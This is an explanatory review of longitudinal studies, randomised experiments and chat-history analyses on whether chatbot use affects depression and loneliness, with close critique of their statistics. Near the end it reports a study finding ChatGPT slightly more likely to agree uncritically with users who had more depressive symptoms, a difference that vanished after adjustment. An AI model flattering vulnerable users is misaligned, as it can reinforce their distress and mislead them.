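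## Studies that followed people over time

The main longitudinal study of general AI use and depressive symptoms is *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, which the team behind the January survey published in *BMJ Mental Health* on 13 May 2026. It found no sign that frequent AI users became more depressed than other people over the following months.

### How to emulate a trial

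In a target trial emulation, researchers describe the randomised trial they would ideally run, then analyse existing data as if it came from that trial. In an ideal trial of AI use, they might tell a random half of several thousand adults to use AI multiple times a week and the other half to use it less, then compare the groups' PHQ-9 scores some months later. They don't have to run this trial, because they can use survey data from people who chose how much to use AI.

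The method has four steps:

1. **Specify the trial.** The researchers decide who could take part, what each group would do and what they would measure. This forces them to replace a vague question ("Does AI cause depression?") with a precise one ("Does using AI multiple times a week or more, rather than less often, change PHQ-9 scores a few months later?").
2. **Fix the starting point.** Each person enters at a particular survey and belongs to whichever group matches their AI use at that time. If researchers used later behaviour instead, someone who became depressed in October and turned to ChatGPT in November would count as a frequent user, and the depression would look like a result of the AI use.
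3. **Make the groups alike at the start.** Suppose that 60 of 100 frequent users are under 45, but only 30 of 100 other people are. Counting each younger person in the second group twice, and each older person four-sevenths of a time, gives 60 and 40 there too. Age can then no longer explain a difference between the groups.
4. **Follow everyone and compare outcomes.**

An emulation can fall short of a real trial at the third step because weighting, unlike random assignment, balances only the factors the researchers measured.

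### The result

The data came from three waves of the same national opt-in survey, run between 18 June 2024 and 8 January 2025. At baseline, 2,862 of 19,099 participants (15.0%) used AI multiple times a week or more, which the researchers called high-frequency use. The comparison group was everyone who used AI less often or not at all, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*. Only 3,109 people (16.3%) returned for a follow-up survey.

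In the main weighted analysis, the change in PHQ-9 scores was 0.18 points lower among frequent users than among the others (95% confidence interval −0.94 to 0.59). The difference was not significant (p = 0.65), and other definitions of the outcome gave no significant effects either.

The confidence interval is more informative than the p-value. It is compatible with effects of frequent AI use ranging from a decrease of almost a point to an increase of about half a point, including no effect. Its width implies a standard error of about 0.39 points. A study this precise would have about a 75% chance of detecting a true one-point effect, but only about a 25% chance of detecting a half-point effect. The emulated trial is therefore fairly good evidence against an average harm of a point or more, but weak evidence against a smaller one.

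### How it fits with the January survey

The two studies were designed to answer different questions, though their results appear to conflict. The top of the emulated trial's interval, 0.59, is below both of the differences that Perlis and colleagues reported in January (1.08 points for people who used AI every day and 0.86 for those who used it multiple times a day).

The January figures are for daily users compared with people who never used AI. The emulated trial's frequent users included people who used AI only a few times a week, and its comparison group included occasional users. These differences could make an effect of daily use look much smaller. Of the 3,984 people in the January survey who used AI multiple times a week or more, 54% used it daily. If daily use raised scores by about one point and less frequent use had no effect, the average rise in such a group would be about half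 a point, which is within the emulated trial's interval but near the top.

The studies also treated earlier mood differently. The January regression compared people of similar age, income and education but had no information on how they had felt before. The emulated trial looked at changes in people's symptom scores, so someone who had always been gloomy would not count as evidence against AI.

However, looking at changes can miss effects that occurred before the first measurement, because the researchers grouped people by how often they already used AI. Suppose someone took up ChatGPT in January 2024 and it raised their PHQ-9 score from 6 to 7 within a month, where it stayed. They would score 7 in both June and December, so the emulated trial would show no change, although AI had made them slightly worse. A randomised trial would avoid this problem because researchers would measure people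 before they changed their habits. An emulation can get closer to that by including only people who have recently started using AI often.

The emulated trial had a reasonable chance of detecting harm that builds gradually, for example as AI use replaces time with friends, because longstanding users should keep getting worse. But if the harm comes quickly and then stops growing, most of it would already have been in the baseline scores.

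The researchers concluded that earlier cross-sectional findings "may have arisen from confounding", in a passage quoted by HMP Global Learning Network. This is plausible, and it could apply to their own January survey. But reverse causation would explain the difference between the survey and the emulated trial just as well. If low mood leads people to use AI, and AI then doesn't affect their mood, a one-off survey will show an association and an emulated trial will show no effect. The emulated trial tested only whether frequent AI use came before a rise in symptoms, not whether a rise in symptoms came before more AI use.

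### The people who did not come back

More than five in six participants have no follow-up score. Because people chose the survey from a list on an online platform, many of those without one probably never saw the later waves, and their absence may have little to do with mood. Missing data on this scale would be a much more serious problem in a clinical trial.

As with joining the survey, a lower return rate among depressed people would not by itself hide harm. Suppose 300 of 1,000 frequent users and 250 of 1,000 others are depressed at follow-up. If 12% of depressed people and 18% of the rest return in both groups, 36 of the 162 returning frequent users are depressed, compared with 30 of the 165 returning others. The odds ratio is 1.29, the same as if everyone had returned.

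The results would be misleading if the frequent users who got worse were especially likely to drop out. If only 9% of them returned, instead of 12%, 27 of the 153 returning frequent users would be depressed. That is 17.6%, slightly less than the 18.2% in the other group, so the data would not show the harm. Researchers can use weights to correct for the kinds of people who drop out, such as the young or those who were already depressed. They cannot do this for people who became depressed later, because nobody measured those people again.

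The follow-up was also short. The study lasted 29 weeks, so participants' first and second scores were at most about seven months apart. An effect that takes years to develop, such as losing touch with friends, would hardly have begun to show.

The emulated trial was published after the January 2026 study but used older data. Its last follow-up was in early January 2025, more than three months before the January 2026 study's survey began. In that survey, 19.1% of people used AI multiple times a week or more, up from 15.0%. The emulated trial therefore cannot show how newer chatbots affect people, or how AI affects the many people who have started using it since.

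### Effects on a minority

Some people could be harmed even if the average effect is close to zero, and the emulated trial had no separate measure of emotional-support use. If one in seven frequent users confided in a chatbot and this raised their scores by three points, while everyone else was unaffected, the average rise would be 0.43 points, which is within the confidence interval. The interval is also compatible with harm to some users and benefit to others that cancel out.

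The researchers looked for differences of this kind with a generalised causal forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree splits people by characteristics such as age or income into groups where the gap in outcomes between treated and untreated people is much larger in one group than in the other. Averaging the trees gives a predicted effect for each person, and researchers can then test whether the effect is actually larger among people with high predicted effects. In the emulated trial, the result of this test was not significant (p = 0.81).

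This is less reassuring than it sounds. A forest can split people only by characteristics in the data, so it could have identified those who confided in AI only if some other recorded characteristic distinguished them. It also needs a large sample. *Causal Forests in Practice* applied the method to a Canadian trial of food coupons with 263 participants, found no significant variation in effects, and used simulations to estimate how large a sample would have been needed. The emulated trial was much bigger, but if frequent users returned at the average rate, only about 470 of them had a second score. An estimate of an effect confined to a quarter of them would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way.

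The researchers say they cannot rule out "substantial effects in a very small subset of individuals", but judging by the arithmetic, that subset could be larger. Their statement that AI use is unlikely to increase depressive symptoms "among most US adults" is easier to defend, at least for the levels of use and the few months they studied.

### Testing both directions

To find out whether low mood leads to AI use, researchers have to measure both things at least twice. They usually analyse the results with a cross-lagged panel model, which is a pair of regressions. For loneliness and chatbot use, it looks like this:

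loneliness now = *a* × loneliness before + *b* × chatbot use before

chatbot use now = *c* × chatbot use before + *d* × loneliness before

The coefficients *a* and *c* measure how stable loneliness and chatbot use are from one survey to the next. The cross-lagged coefficients are *b* and *d*. If *b* is positive, then among people who were equally lonely in the last survey, those who used chatbots more were lonelier in the next one. If *d* is positive, then among people who used chatbots equally in the last survey, the lonelier ones used them more in the next one. When both are positive, researchers often describe a vicious cycle.

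The model can easily show a cycle that does not exist. Suppose heavy and occasional chatbot users all rate their loneliness 6 out of 10. The heavy users are normally at 8 but happened to have a good week, while the occasional users are always at 6. By the next survey, the heavy users are back at 8. The model assumes both groups started out equally lonely, so the rise looks like an effect of chatbot use.

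The size of this error can be calculated. Suppose that loneliness and chatbot use are both fixed traits, which the surveys measure imperfectly, and that neither affects the other. Scores for loneliness have a correlation of 0.6 from one survey to the next, as do scores for chatbot use. The correlation between loneliness and chatbot use is 0.3, whichever surveys the two scores come from. In standardised units, the cross-lagged coefficient is then

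*b* = (0.3 − 0.6 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.3²) = 0.12 / 0.91 = 0.13,

and *d* is the same. So a study could report significant effects of 0.13 in both directions when there are none at all.

With three or more surveys, researchers can use a random-intercept model to estimate each person's usual level and then examine only departures from it. They can test, for example, whether people who are lonelier than they usually are go on to use chatbots more than they usually do. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* applied this kind of model to four yearly rounds of data. Adolescents who generally used social media more were not generally more depressed (a standardised association of −0.01, from −0.04 to 0.02). The model estimated year-to-year changes within each adolescent separately from this comparison between adolescents.

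Even this model cannot account for a shared cause that changes over time, such as losing a job. Surveys four months apart may also miss short-lived effects, such as a low mood the morning after an evening with a chatbot.

### Loneliness over a year

The longest study to test both directions is *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, by Folk and Dunn. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 adults from Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia completed at least one of four surveys, given four months apart. Of these, 979 completed all four and another 466 completed three. This is a much better return rate than in the emulated trial.

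Folk and Dunn asked how often people had used chatbots socially in the past four months, such as for companionship, regular conversation or advice on life decisions. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had done so. They measured loneliness with a single question about feeling emotionally isolated and with a broader scale of social connection.

People who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected later. More chatbot use did predict feeling more emotionally isolated four months later. The abstract gives only that direction for isolation, but Hedrih and the Association for Psychological Science both report that isolation also predicted later chatbot use.

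Dunn suggests that the results differ because social connection is part of a person's stable self-image, which a chatbot is unlikely to change within months, whereas feelings of isolation come and go. That makes sense, but single questions also tend to be noisier than longer scales, and this noise can make lasting differences between people look like effects in a cross-lagged model. The result that loneliness comes before chatbot use is the firmer of the two, since it held on both measures.

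Folk and Dunn also asked about major events such as moving house, breaking up or becoming a parent. Breakups tended to come before a fall in social connection but not before a rise in chatbot use, so they are unlikely to be the shared cause behind the association. Other upheavals could be, such as illness or unemployment, which are not among the events Hedrih lists.

None of this contradicts the emulated trial, because social use is probably a small part of all AI use. Chatbots could make people who use them socially a little lonelier without changing the average PHQ-9 score among everyone who uses AI a few times a week.

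### Students in China

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) surveyed 1,200 students at four colleges three times in one semester, about eight weeks apart. All of them had recently used a chatbot such as DeepSeek or Doubao. Hu measured their loneliness, their anxiety about social situations, and how much support they felt they got from the chatbot, with statements such as "When using AI chat tools, I feel cared for". The table shows the main standardised coefficients.

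| Earlier measure | Later measure | First to second survey | Second to third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support from AI | Loneliness | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.17 |
| Support from AI | Social anxiety | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Social anxiety | Loneliness | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Students who felt supported by AI were later more anxious around people, and that anxiety was associated with more loneliness. But over the second interval, feeling supported by AI was also directly associated with less loneliness, and this association was larger than the indirect one through anxiety (0.04). The direct association applied mainly to students who already had supportive friends and family. Among those with little such support, feeling supported by AI was not significantly associated with later loneliness.

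Folk and Dunn found that chatbot use was followed by more isolation, whereas Hu found that support from AI was followed by less loneliness. The results may differ because use and support are different measures. A student who talks to DeepSeek for three hours a night and feels no better would score high on use but low on support. Hu's scale partly measures how well the conversations went, so high scorers are likely to be people whom chatbots suit.

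Hu's results warrant considerable caution. The random-intercept model did not produce a stable solution, so the coefficients come from an ordinary cross-lagged model, which Hu revised after the first version fitted poorly. Coefficients of 0.16 are not much bigger than the 0.13 that fixed traits alone produced in the example above. Adding the full set of control variables also changed the link between AI support and later loneliness from −0.09 to −0.17, so that estimate depends heavily on which controls are included. The model allowed for effects in the other direction, but Hu's main results do not include coefficients for whether anxious or lonely students later felt more supported by AI.

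The depression scores are strange as well. Hu used the PHQ-9 only as a control variable, but reports that 69.5%, 55.0% and 72.9% of students scored 10 or more in the three surveys. These are extremely high shares for students recruited through ordinary classes. The share also jumped between the second and third surveys while the average score barely changed (12.39 and 12.45, with a similar spread). That is very hard to produce, so at least one of the figures may be wrong.

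### Depression and dependence on AI

The best evidence on whether depression leads to AI use, rather than the other way around, comes from younger people. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* describes what appears to be the same study, and adds that wanting to escape and wanting company helped to explain the link. An adolescent who dreads school might spend the evening chatting with an AI character to avoid thinking about it.

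Reverse causation would produce this pattern, which also fits the emulated trial's finding of no effect in the opposite direction. But dependence differs from frequent use, and questionnaires about dependence tend to measure distress as well as habits. Evidence from following adolescents over time is also especially limited, according to the review.

A study with several surveys cannot always test whether AI dependence leads to distress or the reverse. Liu, Gu and Shi (2026), in *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress*, measured AI dependence among 865 Chinese undergraduates in November 2025, self-esteem in February 2026 and distress in May. Students who depended more on AI in November tended to be more distressed in May, with a correlation of 0.31. Because nobody measured distress in November, this correlation does not show that dependence came first. It could also arise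 if students who were distressed all year relied more on AI to get through coursework. Liu and colleagues say that their design cannot show change within a person, or causation, because they measured each variable only once.

A smaller study shows that emotional attachment to AI can grow without any prior rise in distress. In summer 2024, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, 2025) asked 89 people to talk to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about matters such as stress, relationships or health for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks. Another 60 carried on as usual. In the first group, attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points, and people became more comfortable asking it for personal help. The researchers had assigned these conversations, so increased loneliness was not the reason people started them.

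The study cannot show what this did to their mood, because Chandra and colleagues measured loneliness only when they selected participants and did not include a depression questionnaire in their weekly surveys. Even with one, the study would have been too small to reliably detect a difference like the one in the January survey, which was 0.16 standard deviations between everyday users and non-users. That would take more than 600 people per group, and they had aimed for 64, enough to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation.

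## Randomised experiments

In a randomised experiment, researchers choose at random who uses AI, so each group should contain similar numbers of lonely people, unemployed people and people with a history of depression, even if the researchers never asked about these things. This removes confounding at the start, and it also removes reverse causation, because a participant's mood can't affect which group they are put in.

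Most experiments also last only a few weeks, so they miss effects that take years to develop. They include only people willing to change their habits, often for money. People who talk to a chatbot because a researcher asked them to may have different conversations from people who seek one out. If unhappy people drop out of one group more than the other, the groups are no longer comparable. Participants also know whether they are using a chatbot, unlike patients in a drug trial that uses dummy pills, so their expectations may affect their answers.

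### Two weeks without AI

The experiment closest to the January survey's question took AI away from people who already used it. Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues, a team led from Stanford, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They told 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to give them up for one day. In *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026), Dora Zhao explained that many earlier experiments had studied what happens when people start using AI, and her team wanted to know about sustained use. They borrowed the design from experiments in which people gave up social media.

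A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. Of those who finished the two-week break, 81% kept to it completely. The researchers compared the groups as originally assigned, including people who broke the rules. Excluding them would have undone some of the randomisation, since the people who can't manage two weeks without ChatGPT may be the loneliest.

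Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the two-week group relative to the one-day group (p = 0.03). People in the two-week group also reported seeing others in person more often (0.18) and having more social support (0.10). The result for time spent socialising is less clear than the abstract suggests, because the average increase in the daily surveys was not significant (p = 0.08), although the gap between the groups widened as the days passed.

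The fall in loneliness is small and uncertain. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19. Zhao and colleagues had planned the study to detect a difference of 0.30, and when a study is too small to detect an effect reliably, a significant result tends to overestimate it. If the true effect were 0.05, a study this precise would get a significant result only about one time in five, and the estimate would then be at least 0.09. The researchers also analysed all the surveys, although their registered plan was to use only the first and last. They report that the planned method gave estimates of similar size and direction.

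In the two-week group, 86% of participants completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group, probably because the bonus for completing the break was $80 for two weeks and $5.71 for one day. This uneven dropout could bias the result if loneliness was falling among the extra people who left the one-day group. By a rough calculation, their loneliness would have to have fallen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation more than that of the people who stayed to produce the whole effect, which is a large difference. Dropout could more easily account for part of the effect.

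The volunteers were also unusual in being willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Anyone who felt unable to do without it would have refused, so the experiment provides little evidence about the most dependent users.

Zhao and colleagues do not list a depression questionnaire among their measures. The closest measures were emotional state and general psychological well-being, and giving up AI had no significant effect on either. Two weeks after the break, the difference in emotional state was 0.08 standard deviations (p = 0.29), apparently in favour of those who had given AI up for longer. That implies a confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.22, which includes the difference of 0.16 standard deviations in depressive symptoms that the January survey found between everyday users and non-users. So the experiment gives no evidence that AI lowers mood, but it could easily have missed an effect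 of that size.

Loneliness was still lower at the same follow-up (−0.16, p = 0.02), when people were free to use AI again. This may be a lasting benefit of two weeks of seeing more people. The break may also not have entirely ended, since the two-week group still reported using AI less than the others. ChatGPT account records did not show a significant difference in use, but only about half of the participants shared them.

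### Lonelier from practical use?

Productivity was the most frequent use of AI for 84.4% of the people in this experiment, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their past conversations. This fits poorly with the popular reading of the January survey, that the harm comes from people seeking emotional support. If confiding in a chatbot were the only harmful use, taking AI away from these people, who mostly did not confide in it, should have made very little difference.

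It also seems to conflict with the survey, where personal use was associated with more symptoms and work use was not. Part of the conflict arises because many of the practical questions people ask ChatGPT at home would have counted as "personal use" in the survey.

Such use could make people lonelier by displacing human contact. Zhao and colleagues found limited direct evidence of this. In 7.7% of the written answers, people in the two-week group mentioned turning to someone for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI. Another 18.8% described seeking more contact in general, and 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives. Working hours did not change significantly, so people do not seem to have made time for more company by working less.

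The fall in loneliness after people stopped using AI was unrelated to how long they normally spent with it each day. If AI displaces human contact, the heaviest users should have benefited most. The fall was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over time. That explanation is reasonable, but account age was not randomised, and early adopters may differ from later ones in many other ways.

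OpenAI paid for the participants' compensation through a research grant, but had no role in the design or analysis.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, reports an earlier experiment that increased people's AI use instead of reducing it. The researchers asked 981 people to use a chatbot every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of three formats (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, but depressive symptoms were not among the main outcomes.

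None of the assigned conditions had a main effect. On average, people told to discuss personal matters ended up no lonelier than people told to discuss something else, and whether the chatbot spoke aloud made no overall difference. An earlier version of the abstract reported that personal conversations slightly increased loneliness, so that finding seems to have depended on how the researchers analysed the data.

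Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the lack of a main effect does not rule out the possibility that all nine versions increased loneliness equally. The trial was also too small to detect a subtle difference. With about 327 people assigned to each kind of conversation, a simple comparison of two kinds has a margin of error of roughly 0.15 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect that Zhao and colleagues later found.

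According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. This result does not show that longer use caused the difference, because the researchers randomised the format and topic of the chats but let people decide how long to talk. For example, a woman who was asked to chat for five minutes a day but has just separated from her husband might talk for an hour every night. She would probably be lonelier than others in her group at the end of the month, and the chatbot may have had nothing to do with it.

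Cathy Mengying Fang similarly warned against concluding that more use necessarily harms people. To test whether it does, the researchers would also have had to assign how long each person talked, for example five minutes for some and an hour for others.

### A month of personal conversations

In early 2026, the Paris economists Fréget, Reshef and Senik ran an experiment with the comparison group that the MIT and OpenAI trial lacked. They asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, 2026). *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) puts the number of participants at 12,365.

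People assigned to the conversations became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, reported more depressed mood and ate more dinners alone. According to Osmonbekov, they also spent less time with friends and relatives, although they rated the conversations as pleasant.

The economists' analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, set out two opposing predictions before the experiment began. Talking to AI might help people put their worries into words and give them the confidence to see others, or it might keep them dwelling on their problems and take the place of human company. The results fit the second prediction on every type of outcome, so they are harder to dismiss as chance than a single bad result would be.

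This is the strongest experimental evidence that a particular kind of AI use lowers mood, but it has several weaknesses. The measure of depression was a single question about how depressed people had felt the day before, on a scale from 0 to 10. One bad day would affect that answer far more than it would affect a PHQ-9 score.

The abstract also describes the effects as "consistently adverse" without giving their size. In a sample this big, a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations, a quarter of the difference in the January survey, would be statistically significant even if a fifth of the participants dropped out. The effects may be larger than that.

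It is also unclear how much of the harm came from AI, because the control group had no daily task. Some people may feel worse if they spend part of every day on their feelings and concerns, whether they type into ChatGPT or write in a notebook. Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that the conversations might "prolong rumination", and a notebook could do that too. A third group keeping a diary would have helped to separate the effect of AI from the effect of daily reflection.

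Finally, many of the participants would presumably not have chosen to confide in AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people recalled an emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a person. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. People who had asked for AI rated its support as better than a human's, but people who had wanted a human did not. An experiment that tells everybody to confide in AI may therefore make it look worse than it is for people who choose it.

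Against that, the French participants enjoyed their conversations on average and still became lonelier, so a good conversation doesn't guarantee a good month.

Shi and colleagues also found that talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had wanted a human. The researchers had assigned the partner at random, so the conversation must have caused the change. When they reanalysed data from the 981 people in the MIT and OpenAI trial, they found a similar shift towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal. This supports one half of the vicious cycle that Jodi Halpern described, although it concerns what people said they would prefer, not what they later did.

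### Company from a chatbot

Experiments with chatbots designed to keep people company have had better results, at least in the short run. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) measured how lonely people felt before and after a 15-minute conversation. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI chatbot be your friend?*, a deliberately useless bot had no effect, a helpful but unemotional one had a small effect, and a friendly, empathetic one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. The benefit appeared again when people had such a conversation every day for a week.

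Longer experiments have not found a lasting benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games. Replika had no significant effect on loneliness or on how people rated their social lives. Word games are a better comparison than doing nothing because both groups had a daily task and the same attention from the researchers.

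Another trial, described in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, had 296 first-semester university students spend two weeks texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting a randomly chosen fellow student or writing a short journal entry each day. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the chatbot eased negative mood, but only the students who texted another student were less lonely at the end. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners. The researchers think the students who texted Sam may have missed the chance to give support as well as receive it.

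With about 100 students in each group, this trial could not have detected an effect as small as the one in the deactivation experiment. It provides fair evidence that a chatbot relieves loneliness less than a fellow student does, but none that chatbots make students lonelier.

These results are compatible with the French ones if timing matters. Someone who talks to a chatbot in the evening may feel less alone 15 minutes later, which De Freitas and colleagues would record, but may also skip a dinner with friends, which Fréget and colleagues would record.

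### Chatbots as treatment

The main favourable evidence on AI and depression comes from trials of chatbots built to treat mental health problems. Heinz and colleagues (2025), cited in the January paper, randomly assigned 210 adults to use a treatment chatbot or join a waiting list, and symptoms fell more in the chatbot group. But a 2026 trial in women who were pregnant or had recently given birth found no benefit.

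Three reviews that pool such trials report average reductions in depressive symptoms of 0.40 to 0.46 standard deviations, but they differ in how certain the reduction is.

| Review | Trials or comparisons | Effect on depression | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* | 10 | −0.40 | −0.62 to −0.17 |
| *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (young people) | 17 | −0.43 | −0.62 to −0.23 |
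| *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* | 11 | −0.46 | −1.02 to 0.10 |

The last interval includes zero, yet the same review gives a p-value of 0.01, which would normally mean the interval excluded zero. The two figures probably come from different methods, and the wide interval is the safer guide because it allows for how much results varied between trials. The review estimates that the true effect in a new setting could be anywhere from a very large benefit (−1.50) to a considerable harm (0.58).

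Many of the chatbots in these reviews also work differently from ChatGPT. Some follow a script, and others pick the most suitable reply from a prewritten set. In the review of young people, both types significantly reduced depression. Generative chatbots, which compose their own replies, did not significantly reduce it, although the estimate for them was very imprecise.

Even a perfect trial of a treatment chatbot would not show how daily AI use affects people, because a course of structured sessions for people who want help has little in common with using ChatGPT every day for emails, homework and recipes. Comparing a treatment with a waiting list can also exaggerate its benefit, since people on the list know they are getting nothing yet.

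One small trial comes closer, because it included ordinary ChatGPT and used the PHQ-9. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 44 people to a therapy app, 60 to ChatGPT and 43 to neither. Over three weeks, the ChatGPT group was supposed to have nine conversations of at least ten minutes about whatever was bothering them, treating ChatGPT as an AI therapist. Their PHQ-9 scores fell by 0.44 standard deviations relative to the group with no chatbot (p = 0.02). The therapy app had a similar effect (0.47).

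Taken at face value, this benefit is almost three times as large as the difference in the January survey, and in the opposite direction. But the p-value implies a confidence interval from roughly 0.07 to 0.81, so the benefit could be anything from trivial to very large. On a second depression questionnaire, the ChatGPT group improved by only 0.12, which was not significant. Kuta and colleagues had not registered a prediction about how ChatGPT would compare with no chatbot, and they did not correct for testing several outcomes.

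The participants were not typical either. They came from online advertisements, emails and a mental well-being app owned by the same company as the therapy app. Many were therefore probably hoping that a chatbot would help, which would make them more likely to report an improvement.

The results of the trial by Kuta and colleagues conflict with those of the French experiment, even though both asked people to discuss personal matters with general-purpose AI. The French result deserves more weight for the average adult because that experiment was more than 80 times as large and its main outcomes were registered in advance. The trial by Kuta and colleagues may be a better guide to people seeking help with a problem. A few deliberate conversations a week may also be better for people than a compulsory one every day.

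### Depression as distinct from loneliness

Headlines about these experiments often move freely between loneliness and depression, but most of the experiments measured only the first.

| Experiment | What people did | Loneliness | Depression or mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Gave up AI for two weeks | Fell | No significant change in emotional state |
| Fang and colleagues | Used one of nine versions of a chatbot | No main effect of version | Not a main outcome |
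| Fréget and colleagues | Had daily personal conversations with AI | Rose | Depressed mood "yesterday" rose |
| UBC News | Texted a chatbot for two weeks | Did not fall | Negative mood fell |
| Kuta and colleagues | Discussed their problems with ChatGPT | Not measured | PHQ-9 fell, second questionnaire did not change significantly |

Loneliness and mood can change separately, so a result for one is a poor substitute for a result for the other. People who gave up AI became less lonely without a detectable improvement in mood, while students who texted Sam felt better but did not become less lonely.

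Loneliness can still lead to depression, and the possible size of this effect can be roughly estimated. Suppose each standard deviation of extra loneliness adds half a standard deviation of depressive symptoms, which would be a strong effect. The fall in loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations in the deactivation experiment would then reduce symptoms by 0.05 standard deviations, or about a third of a point on the PHQ-9. The larger fall of 0.16 at the follow-up would reduce them by about half a point. The difference between everyday users and non-users in the January survey was 1.08 points, so even under these generous assumptions, loneliness of this kind would explain a third to a half of it.

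Researchers would need more than 6,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a third of a point, and Zhao and colleagues had about 300. The French experiment was nearly large enough, but it tested personal conversations and did not use the PHQ-9. None of these experiments assigned people to use AI for everyday tasks, or to stop, and then gave them a depression questionnaire.

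## Conversation records, case reports and people at higher risk

Conversation records show how people use AI when no experimenter has told them to use it or to stop, and the records don't depend on anyone's memory. In July 2026, Sehgal and colleagues used them to find out whether people with more depressive symptoms use ChatGPT differently.

### Depressive symptoms and ChatGPT histories

Sehgal and colleagues recruited 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. All had used ChatGPT for at least a month and said they used it at least weekly. They donated their exported chat histories, 187,093 conversations in total, and filled in the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the question about self-harm. Of the participants, 195 scored 10 or more.

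A language model, GPT-4o mini, labelled the topic of every conversation and looked for signs such as loneliness or harsh self-criticism. It also rated ChatGPT's replies in some conversations.

| Measure | Score below 10 | Score of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations per person (median) | 106 | 101 |
| Months in which they used ChatGPT (median) | 13 | 11 |
| Conversations about mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
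| Conversations about problems with other people | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| Conversations showing loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Conversations showing sustained self-criticism or hopelessness | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Conversations between 11 pm and 5 am | 9.7% | 14.2% |

People with more symptoms did not use ChatGPT more, but they used it later at night and brought more personal problems to it. These differences remained after adjustment for characteristics such as age and gender. People with more symptoms also used "I", "she" and "he" more often and words about work less often.

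The two groups still overlapped heavily. At these rates, a typical high scorer had about six conversations about mental health in roughly a year, compared with about three for a typical low scorer. Sehgal and colleagues also trained software to guess from people's messages who had scored 10 or more. Given one person from each group, it would pick the higher scorer about 59 times out of 100, only slightly better than chance.

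Some of the differences are also close to being symptoms themselves. The PHQ-8 covers bad sleep, so high scorers are more likely to be awake at 3 am whether or not they use ChatGPT. It also covers feeling like a failure, and people who feel that way will probably mention it to a chatbot now and then.

ChatGPT treated the two groups much the same. It recommended seeing a professional in 16.9% of high scorers' exchanges about health and 16.0% of other users', although high scorers revealed more about themselves and asked for support more often. These rates are hard to judge because "health" covers physical complaints as well as mental ones. ChatGPT also seemed slightly more likely to agree uncritically with high scorers, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for topic, the version of ChatGPT and other factors. It probably arose because high scorers more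 often raised subjects on which ChatGPT tends to agree.

### What the histories add

The January survey treated everyone who used AI every day as one group, but the chat histories suggest that what people discuss matters more than how often they use AI. The chat histories don't contradict the January result, though. Their sample had 766 people, so a correlation as small as the survey's 0.05 would usually go undetected, and it included no non-users for comparison. Judging by the number of conversations, most participants weren't daily users either.

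The histories also have gaps. Someone who confides in ChatGPT every night may be unwilling to share those conversations with researchers, or may have deleted them. The labels came from a language model, and Sehgal and colleagues describe them as exploratory and unvalidated.

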